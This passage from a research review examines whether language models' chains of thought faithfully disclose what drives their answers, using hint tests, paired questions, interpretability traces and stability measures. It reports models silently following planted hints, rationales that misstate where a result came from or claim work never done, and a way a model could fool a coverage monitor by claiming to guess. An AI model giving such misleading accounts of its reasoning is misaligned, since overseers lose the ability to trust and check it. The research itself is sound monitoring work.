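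Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used GPQA questions that each model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. This filter matters because a model may be readier to take a hint when it doesn't know the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it roughly halved how often the model followed the complex hints. To allow for chance, they measured

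excess silent following = (share that follow the hint without mentioning it) − (share that pick the same option with no hint)

With a simple hint in the metadata, the excess ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that needed calculation, the excess fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but disclosed nearly all of them.

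How often a model followed hints poorly predicted how often it omitted them from its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but omitted them at only an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and omitted them most often. Outsiders usually see only a summary of the reasoning of closed models such as GPT-5.5, so the full reasoning may have mentioned some of the hints that the summary left out.

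The drop for complex hints is encouraging, but it has two possible explanations. A model may be unable to work out the hint silently, or it may be less likely to act on a hint when it has to write out the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

They also found that models often wrote out the working when they didn't need to. Opus 4.8 could do most of the multi-digit multiplications in the hints without written steps. Yet silent following didn't exceed 30% for any pairing of a model with a type of complex hint. Further training could remove disclosure that isn't necessary for reaching the answer, so it is less secure than disclosure a model can't avoid.

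### Cues that arrive through tools

In most hint tests, the cue is part of the user's message. A model working as an agent also reads emails, files and search results that it fetches with tools, and any of these could sway its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sources by placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result.

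Their cues were preferences instead of answers. In one scenario, the model helps with a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others were raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than mention. The rationale had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then calculated

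silent adoption = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose rationale records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those rationales record the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The 77-point difference makes OLMo look worse than it is, because the model seldom followed the tool cues. Silent adoption, which accounts for how often a model follows the cues, was also higher for tool cues in every model, by 3 to 21 points. Models also recorded the decision less often for raw material than for summaries, even when they rated the two about equally clear.

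Telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often adopted cues in the user's message without acknowledging them.

Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call into the transcript themselves, so the models didn't choose to look anything up, and each gave only one response. Tailoring an answer to its reader can also be reasonable, for example when the reader is a beginner. The result still casts some doubt on premise 3, because a model that discloses a note in the question may not disclose the same note when it's in a file.

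### Influences nobody planted

A hint test covers only the cues that the experimenter planted. A model that discloses all six of Young's hints could still favour the longest or first option without saying so in its rationales. The test also works only when the hint changes the model's answer. If the note gives the baker's answer as 3, and the model would have answered 3 anyway, the experimenter can't tell whether the model calculated the answer or copied it.

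Most of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, where a model can usually write a plausible case for a wrong option. Justifying a wrong answer is harder in a word problem. To reach 4 bags, the rationale needs a false step such as "72 − 45 = 36" or an unsupported jump to the answer, and a careful grader would catch either one. The influence of a correct hint is harder to detect, because a model can copy the 3 and write three correct lines above it.

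There is some evidence that a model can follow hints in arithmetic without disclosing them, at least when training makes them worth following. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a model trained on problems with hints, 75% of which were right, so always following the hint would give about 75% accuracy. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often, but its rationales still rarely mentioned them.

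Automating the search for influences is one way to look beyond cues that researchers choose. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models propose factors that might affect decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They counted a factor as a hidden bias if it had a statistically significant effect on the decisions and the rationales did not cite it as a reason. Across seven models, the search found factors such as Spanish fluency and writing formality, along with others that researchers had already found by hand, including gender and race. The search is still limited to factors that the language models propose.

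### Yes to both questions

Another approach is to ask a question in two opposite forms and check whether the answers are consistent. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", comparing things such as film release dates and the locations of places. One answer in each pair should be Yes and the other No.

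Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of them its explanation was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the places were swapped, the correct answer was Yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs. Its explanation this time was that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. Each explanation seems tolerable alone, but they are inconsistent because the first relies on comparing places on different continents.

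A model can contradict itself by accident, so the revised version of the study, published in 2026, sets three conditions before a pair counts as unfaithful:

- The share of right answers differs by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- Across all the questions that make the same comparison, the model leans towards Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- The question it does worse on is the one whose right answer goes against that lean.

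The rates ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs remain ambiguous after filtering, so ambiguity could account for much of a rate below 1%, though not for GPT-4o-mini's 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% with a short thinking budget is also low partly because the model failed to commit to Yes or No at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With the longest budget, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model sometimes invented reasons for a Yes or No on questions where it had previously given neither.

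Differences in recall could also explain many of the unfaithful pairs, without any influence from the lean. Rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reason honestly from those facts. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for one film, without any change of argument. But in 18% the model kept the facts and changed the argument, as with the river, which different recall can't explain. Probes also found traces of the lean in the model's activations before the reasoning began. For the 18%, the better explanation is that something other than the stated argument favoured the answer, and the rationale left it out.

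### A proof that skips the proof

In the same study, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for omissions in solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. They kept only solutions with correct answers and searched for steps that were plainly illogical, mattered to the stated argument and did not acknowledge a gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking screened the steps first, and people reviewed the ones it flagged.

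One problem is to find the whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + 3*b*<sup>*n*</sup> = 4*c*<sup>*n*</sup> has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking found a solution for *n* = 1. It then tried a single set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The conclusion is correct, but the solution contains no such examination. When shown this step in a separate conversation, the same model classified it as invalid.

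This resembles the overgeneralisation that Mang and colleagues found in a much smaller model, but here the text also describes work that it doesn't show. The model may have recalled the answer, done some of the work in its forward passes or just guessed. Recall of the particular problem doesn't explain every case, because such steps also appeared in solutions to the 2024 exam, which came after the models' training data ended. The three reasoning models took these shortcuts less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by about 17 percentage points.

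### The sum of 36 and 59

All these tests infer a hidden influence from the model's answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to observe one inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy built from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, and traced which features led to which words. They then suppressed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the trace.

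One hint test also traced the model's internal computation. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer as 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. The trace showed that it divided the suggested 4 by the 5 from the later multiplication step, then wrote the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved the output away from 0.8, and changing the suggested answer changed the working to match. The 36 in the baker's "72 − 45 = 36" could arise in the same way, as the number needed to reach 4 bags. When the problem was the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

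In the better-known case, Haiku added 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92, and the other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Those steps are all correct, but none of them match the mechanism in the trace.

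Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. The suppression experiments make the traces more credible than the graphs alone would, but the traces may still leave out some of the mechanism.

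Haiku explained how it did the sum after it had answered 95, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so if Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" in one, later forward passes could have used those numbers. The case is therefore good evidence against trusting explanations that a model gives after answering, but much weaker evidence against trusting a rationale written beforehand.

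A single line of a rationale can also leave out how the model reached its result. When a model writes "72 − 45 = 27", it computes the 27 in its forward passes, perhaps by a mix of estimates and memorised digits that the line doesn't describe. The omission hardly matters to a grader who wants to know which quantities the model combined, but it matters more to one who wants to know whether the model's way of subtracting would also work on larger numbers.

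## Completeness and how much a rationale must say

A rationale always leaves something out, such as how the model subtracts 45 from 72. Premise 3 requires only that nothing decisive is missing, which researchers interpret in three ways. Barez and colleagues want the text to state every critical cause of the answer, as a simplified causal model would. Others consider a text complete if someone who has read it would learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt. The third interpretation, coverage, requires that a reader be able to get from the problem to the answer without supplying any inferences.

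A rationale for the baker's problem can meet one of these requirements and fail another:

| Case | States every decisive cause | Holds the prompt's relevant information | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note gives the answer as 3; the model copies it and writes the three correct lines | No | Yes | Yes |
| With no note, the model writes only "27 ÷ 9 = 3" | No | Yes | No |
| With no note, the model writes "It depends on the 6 trays of 12, the 45 rolls sold and the 9 per bag" | Yes | Yes | No |
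| The model always writes the three correct lines, but a note changes its answer from 3 to 4 | No | No | Only for the answer 3 |

### Counting the missing information

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) put the second meaning into exact terms. They treat the prompt *P*, the rationale *C* and the answer *A* as quantities that vary from run to run, and they ask three things of a faithful rationale:

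sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low

completeness: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to 0

necessity: *A* depends causally on *C*

*H*(*A* | *C*) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the rationale, measured here in bits. It is 0 if the text settles the answer and 1 if it leaves two equally likely answers. *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt would remove:

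*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) = *H*(*A* | *C*) − *H*(*A* | *P*, *C*)

Necessity is different, because no collection of transcripts can establish it. Someone has to change the text and see what happens to the answer.

Suppose half the prompts contain a note giving the baker's answer as 4. The model always writes the same three correct lines, then answers 4 if there was a note and 3 if there wasn't. To someone who reads only those lines, the two answers are equally likely, so *H*(*A* | *C*) is 1 bit. The prompt and the lines together determine the answer, so *H*(*A* | *P*, *C*) is 0. The 1-bit difference is the information the lines leave out, which is whether the prompt contained the note.

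The figure depends on the share of prompts that contain the note. If only one in ten does, the figure falls to 0.47 bits, even though the model responds to the note exactly as before.

A value of zero also doesn't mean that the text mentions the note. Suppose the model writes "72 − 45 = 36" and "36 ÷ 9 = 4" whenever it sees the note. The text then determines the answer, so no information is missing, but the reader never learns about the note. The same would be true if the model ended the three correct lines with "So the answer is 4". Completeness in this sense is therefore a much weaker requirement than stating every decisive cause.

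Completeness also follows from perfect sufficiency, because no uncertainty remains for the prompt to remove. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model that answers at random can be complete without being sufficient. These two properties are therefore not fully independent, although Jia and colleagues call all three of their properties logically independent.

### Estimates of the three quantities

To estimate sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the rationale to a separate reference model and measure how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two properties, they block the answer's attention either to the prompt or to the rationale. They then measure how far the answer probabilities shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

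KL-DE = *D*( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*) ), with the prompt blocked

KL-Nec = *D*( *p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*) ), with the rationale blocked

A low KL-DE should indicate completeness and a high KL-Nec should indicate necessity, but the estimates can differ from the definitions. In the example with the note, a model given only the three correct lines would not assign 3 and 4 equal probability. It might give 3 a probability of 0.95. KL-DE would then be about 4.3 bits when the answer is 4 and 0.07 bits when it is 3, an average of 2.2 bits instead of 1. Blocking attention may also miss some influences. The model computed its internal states for the rationale while attending to the prompt, so those states could carry information about the note to the answer even if the text never mentions it.

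Two other measures use gradients, which show how much a small change to each token's representation would affect the model's prediction of the answer. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of this sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the rationale's share.

Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Using four judge models, they found that Qwen acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen higher, as the entropy and gradient measures did. KL-Nec also separated the two models clearly, but it rated the DeepSeek model higher, possibly because it measures how much a model's answer depends on its rationale. A model that openly follows a hint may follow it just as readily without writing a rationale.

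KL-DE was unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer, which is common after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures. The evidence for these measures is still limited, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time.

### The coverage rubric

Coverage can be measured without access to the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check whether a person could oversee a model by reading its reasoning. A judge model scores each rationale from 0 to 4. The paper's examples were about the hypotenuse of a right triangle, and the ones below adapt them to the baker's problem.

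| Score | What the text contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the necessary steps | A row of dots |
| 1 | Just a few of the relevant ideas and steps | "Some of the rolls go into bags" |
| 2 | Some steps, with several important ones missing | "27 ÷ 9 = 3" |
| 3 | Most of the steps, but not all | "72 − 45 = 27, and 27 ÷ 9 = 3" |
| 4 | All the reasoning needed to reach the answer | The full solution |

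Wrong turns don't lower the score as long as the necessary reasoning is somewhere in the text. A complete solution in German to an English question gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, which is scored separately. On a multiple-choice question, a text that explains the answer as a random guess also gets 4 for coverage, because it is an accurate account of an answer reached without reasoning. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit this rule by reasoning silently and claiming to guess, and they advise checking that such claims are rare.

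They apply the rubric only to correct answers on hard problems, because the written reasoning may be an afterthought if the model could have solved the problem without it, so a strong model's coverage score on GSM8K would mean little. On difficult tests such as AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, five reasoning models from 2025 averaged between 95% and 99% of the maximum score. The exceptions included answers in which Qwen3-235B appeared to guess a crucial step and hide the guess, or claimed to recall a textbook result without explaining it.

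Emmons and colleagues state that coverage is distinct from faithfulness, but their wording doesn't keep the two separate. The rubric in the main text refers to the reasoning that the user would have needed, while the instructions to the judge refer to the reasoning that the model needed. The judge can assess only the first from the text. For example, a model that copied its 3 from a note didn't need any of the three lines.

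### Saying too much

If graders reward every mention of an influence, a model can do well by mentioning everything. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, 2025) point out that an explanation that repeats the whole input would always pass a test that checks for mentions, but wouldn't show which parts mattered.

Siegel and colleagues tested explanations by inserting a word into a problem and checking whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one problem, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a text implied that an old man sweeping the ground was outdoors. It first gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After they inserted "greyish" to describe a building in the text, the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, and its explanation didn't mention the word.

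A good explanation should mention inserted words more often when they change the answer than when they don't. Suppose 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the model mentions 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. The mention rates are 80% and 20%, and the correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is 0.41. If half the words had changed the answer, the same two rates would give a correlation of 0.60. Because the correlation depends on how many words change the answer, Siegel and colleagues also propose a score based only on the two rates. Across 75 models, larger and more capable ones did better on every measure.

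The disclosure rate in a hint test is only the first of these rates, so a rationale that mentions every note in the prompt, including those the model ignored, would get a perfect score.

### Compression or concealment

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply to the 2025 version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that a transformer computes in many parts at once, while a rationale is a single sequence of words, so any rationale has to compress the computation and select what to include. A rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

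Barez and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a sequential account can capture at most one of several simultaneous causal routes, and they describe a rationale that omits an internal shortcut as "lossy, not false". They object to rationales that give other grounds for a hinted answer, which they call actively misleading. They also accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

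Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the usual hint test with three small models, three multiple-choice datasets and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata and black squares marking an option. In roughly 80% or more of the cases where a hint changed the answer, their judge model found that the rationale didn't mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to the rationales that the judge had marked as not mentioning the hint. One replaces the whole rationale with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other uses the method of Tutek and colleagues to make the model unlearn the written steps one at a time, and passes a rationale if unlearning any step changes the answer.

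| Model, dataset and hint | Pass when dots replace the text | Pass the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy, black squares | 61% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OpenbookQA, professor | 30% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC-Easy, professor | 45% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-4B, StrategyQA, professor | 0% | 0% |

The unlearning percentages cover only rationales where the model gave the same answer with and without the text. Some passes may also be accidental. In the third row, unlearning a step changed 7.5% of the answers to unrelated questions. If a rationale has five steps and each carries that risk independently, about a third of rationales would pass by accident, which is close to the 34% observed. Accidental passes can't explain the 94% in the second row, where unlearning changed only about 2% of unrelated answers.

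Both tests concern premise 2. They show that many silent rationales affect the answer, or at least contain steps that match knowledge the model uses, but not that those rationales disclose what premise 3 requires.

A judge can also miss a disclosure that is in the text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) divides a monitor's shortfall into information that the text lacks and information that the monitor fails to extract. Zaman and Srivastava's judge had a large shortfall of the second kind. They labelled 100 rationales by hand and found that the judge had caught only 31% of the real disclosures, and that only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real. These percentages imply about 16 disclosures in the hand labels and 14 reported by the judge, so the judge's overall rate was about right even though most of the rationales it flagged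 contained no disclosure. The results of the other two tests barely changed when they kept only rationales that contained no words from the hint.

### Disclosure over repeated samples

If a model omits a hint only because it compresses, another sample might include it. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 rationales per question and calculated faithful@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* rationales discloses the hint. If *n* samples moved to the hinted answer and *c* of them disclosed the hint, then

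faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With *n* = 16, *c* = 4 and *k* = 4,

faithful@4 = 1 − 495 ÷ 1,820 ≈ 0.73

For a single sample, the figure is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25.

With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, the small models' figures hardly rose. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three hints, but most with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the failure to mention the professor hint is incompleteness. In their view, if a model disclosed hints only at random, its figures would rise similarly for every kind of hint.

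The curves don't support this conclusion. Faithful@*k* must rise with *k* whenever some samples disclose the hint and others don't, so the rise itself isn't evidence of anything. Different base rates can also produce the different shapes. On ARC-Easy, Gemma disclosed the professor hint in 17% of its single answers and the metadata hint in 0.4%. Sixteen independent draws at those rates would contain at least one disclosure 95% and 7% of the time, which gives one steep curve and one nearly flat one. Judging errors could add to the difference. The judge wrongly reported a disclosure in 11% of the rationales that people thought didn't disclose the hint, and it has more opportunity to make that mistake when a rationale mentions the professor in passing than when it never mentions the metadata.

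The experiment shows that the models sometimes disclose the professor hint, but not whether the hint had the same influence on samples that don't mention it.

### Hints that act through the text

Causal mediation analysis addresses that question more directly. It divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Zaman and Srivastava use definitions from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001. Let *x* be the plain question and *x<sub>h</sub>* the question with a hint, and let *c* and *c<sub>h</sub>* be the rationales the model writes for each. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

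direct effect = *p*(*x<sub>h</sub>*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c<sub>h</sub>*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in an answer's probability when the note is added but the old rationale is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the question stays plain but the rationale is replaced with the one the model wrote after seeing the note. Suppose the baker's plain question with its normal rationale gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.05. Adding only the note raises this to 0.25, while substituting only a rationale that contains "72 − 45 = 36" raises it from 0.05 to 0.80. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.75, so the note affects the answer mainly through the rationale, even though the rationale doesn't mention it.

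*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied mediation analysis to GSM8K by changing the problem instead of adding a hint. In the baker's problem, this would mean keeping the question about 45 rolls but supplying the rationale for a version in which the baker sells 36. Accuracy fell by 56 points for ChatGPT and 21 for GPT-4. The direct effects were 1 point for ChatGPT and 30 for GPT-4, so ChatGPT's answers depended more on the rationale than GPT-4's did, and less on the question.

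Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had a clear indirect effect in all three small models on all three datasets, using only rationales that didn't mention it. Metadata hints affected the answer mainly directly, while black squares affected it mainly through the text. In Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning the text written after the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

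Their examples show how a hint can affect the answer by changing the written reasoning. Asked whether a coin could travel along a sea of mercury, a model first wrote that the coin would meet resistance and probably sink, and answered No. When the prompt said that a professor favoured Yes, the model wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along. However, the printed rationales end by stating the answer. If the substituted rationales did too, the model could have copied the answer from the last line, which would make an indirect effect almost certain.

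In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by cutting the text short. They collected 40 multiple-choice problems on which a professor's wrong suggestion swayed a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and chose one silent rationale for each. They cut each rationale after every sentence in turn, placed each fragment after the question with the hint removed, and let the model continue 100 times. The model reached the hinted answer more often as the fragments got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. Since the question no longer contained the hint, only the fragment could have carried its influence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies the same reasoning to 40 silent rationales about medical questions.

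Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. This is good evidence that a rationale that doesn't mention the hint can still be part of the process that produces the answer, at least in a model of this size and for hints strong enough to change its answers.

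### What one reader sees

A reader usually has one rationale and no version of the question without the hint. With a faithful@1 of 0.25, three readers in four would see no mention of the hint. They couldn't detect its influence, even though another sample might have disclosed it and the hint acted through the text of the rationale. Someone who reads about flowing mercury can't tell that the same model gives the opposite answer, with opposite reasons, when the professor's hint is removed.

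Barez and colleagues give a medical example. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook knowledge. The explanation helps a doctor understand and check the diagnosis, but it omits the copying, which is what the doctor most needs to know about. This omission could hide systematic errors that appear only when someone examines the actual computation.

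Compression justifies omitting details such as how the model subtracts, but it is a weaker defence when the text gives the wrong origin for a result. "72 − 45 = 36" presents the 36 as the outcome of a subtraction, when the model may have chosen it to reach the 4 in the note. If so, the rationale is not only incomplete but also misreports where the 36 came from, even if the later division does use it.

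## Stability under resampling, rewording and edited steps

Even a rationale that omits nothing important describes only one run on one problem, while Premise 4 is about other runs and similar problems. If the baker's three lines show a method, the model should get 3 bags when it tries again, and 7 bags when the baker fills 9 trays instead of 6.

### Distance between two explanations

The ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use to measure stability needs explanations made of numbers. With *f*(*x*) as the explanation for input *x*, it is the largest value of

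‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ÷ ‖*x* − *x*′‖

among inputs *x*′ within a small distance *ε* of *x*, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If an input moves by 0.1 and its two scores change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8), the explanation has moved by about 0.57 and the ratio is 5.7. No particular value counts as good enough, so they use the ratio only to compare methods. When the inputs are categories that can't shift by a tiny amount, they pick *x*′ from the other examples in the dataset.

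The formula requires a distance between explanations, which is hard to define for texts. "72 − 45 = 27" and "72 − 45 = 37" differ by one character, but the second leads to a wrong answer. A solution that subtracts bags instead of rolls (8 − 5 = 3) shares almost no lines with the usual one, and both are correct. Researchers can convert each text into a vector and compare the vectors, but the result depends heavily on the texts' topics and much less on their conclusions.

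A similar problem arises even when explanations are already vectors. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each word of a film review by its influence on the predicted sentiment, then averages the similarity of these scores over pairs of reviews with the same label. But two positive reviews may praise different things, and accurate explanations of them should then differ.

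Most tests of rationales avoid the problem by comparing only the final answers. They differ in what they change.

| Test | What changes | Example | What a stable model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Only the random choice of words | Eight continuations after "6 × 12 = 72" | Answers 3 each time |
| Rewording | Names, numbers or phrasing in the problem | The baker fills 9 trays | Gets 108, 63 and then 7 bags |
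| Edited steps | The written steps | "6 × 12 = 81" | Recovers and answers 3 |

### Continuing from the same point

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, cut a rationale short and let the model continue *N* times, usually 128. The stability of the partial rationale is

stability = (continuations that end in *y*) ÷ *N*

where *y* is the answer that the original rationale reached, right or wrong. When *y* is the right answer, this is the same calculation as the soft label in *Math-Shepherd*, except that the model continues its own text.

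Wrong answers can be as stable as right ones. Bachmann and colleagues show stability curves for two questions from the AIME competition, and on both the curves for right and wrong answers look similar. Two questions are too few to establish a general pattern, and *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that right answers reappear more often than wrong ones when a model keeps the start of a rationale and regenerates the rest. Both findings can hold, because right answers can be more stable on average even if some wrong ones are just as stable. Agreement across samples is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer.

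Averages also hide where the instability is. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters generated four new continuations from each of 379 points at which its rationale already had the correct answer. About 96% of the continuations kept that answer, and at 348 of the points all four did. But at the 12 points from which the original rationale had gone on to a wrong answer, just 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct one, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

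An answer may also look settled before the model has finished reasoning about it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can give the right answer when interrupted from whether it keeps giving that answer at every later interruption. *VERS* (2026) treats an answer as settled once the model has given it at four paragraph breaks in a row. On 387 questions, returning that answer immediately scored 39.5%, 13.7 points less than letting the model continue thinking. When the model instead stopped thinking and wrote a normal reply, it scored 49.4%. Most of the gap therefore came from how the model was asked for its answer, and only about 4 points came from the missing reasoning.

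Stability tends to rise as the text gets longer. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among runs that end in the right answer, the chance of reaching it rises on average, or at least doesn't fall, with each added token. The reason is selection. Suppose half of a model's runs on the baker's problem start with the correct product and then reach 3 with probability 0.9, while the other half start with a slip and reach 3 with probability 0.3. Before any step, the chance of a 3 is 0.6. Three quarters of the runs that end in 3 started with the correct product, so among those runs the average chance after the first step is

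0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

The same proof works for any fixed answer, including a wrong one. A rise in the chance of an answer is therefore not a sign of good reasoning, but where it happens in the text is informative. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote correct rationales for AIME 2024 problems that it sometimes got wrong. In 20% of these rationales, the chance of the right answer was still below 5% shortly before the end. Bachmann and colleagues interpret these late jumps as guesses, and they found none in the much larger Qwen3-32B. If the chance of an answer starts near 1, the model would probably have given that answer whatever steps it wrote.

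### New names and numbers

Rewording is a more direct test of premise 4. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested scored higher on the original problems than on the typical set of new versions. Changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that some models had seen the test problems in training, and hypothesised that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

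They also emphasised that accuracy varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. This variation adds little information beyond the average scores, because chance alone could produce it. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its best and worst results over 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

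The drop in the averages is also less certain than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that doesn't treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent results. Only eight models changed significantly. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Długosz and colleagues measured this with

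*γ* = the sum of log<sub>10</sub> *n* over the whole numbers *n* in the problem

The baker's problem, with the numbers 6, 12, 45 and 9, has a *γ* of about 4.5. Multiplying all four numbers by ten would raise *γ* to 8.5 without changing the method of solution. After allowing for *γ*, half of the remaining cases were no longer statistically significant, so part of the apparent failure of reasoning was probably just harder arithmetic. But with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance.

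In 2024 tests, adding an irrelevant fact to a math problem lowered models' accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

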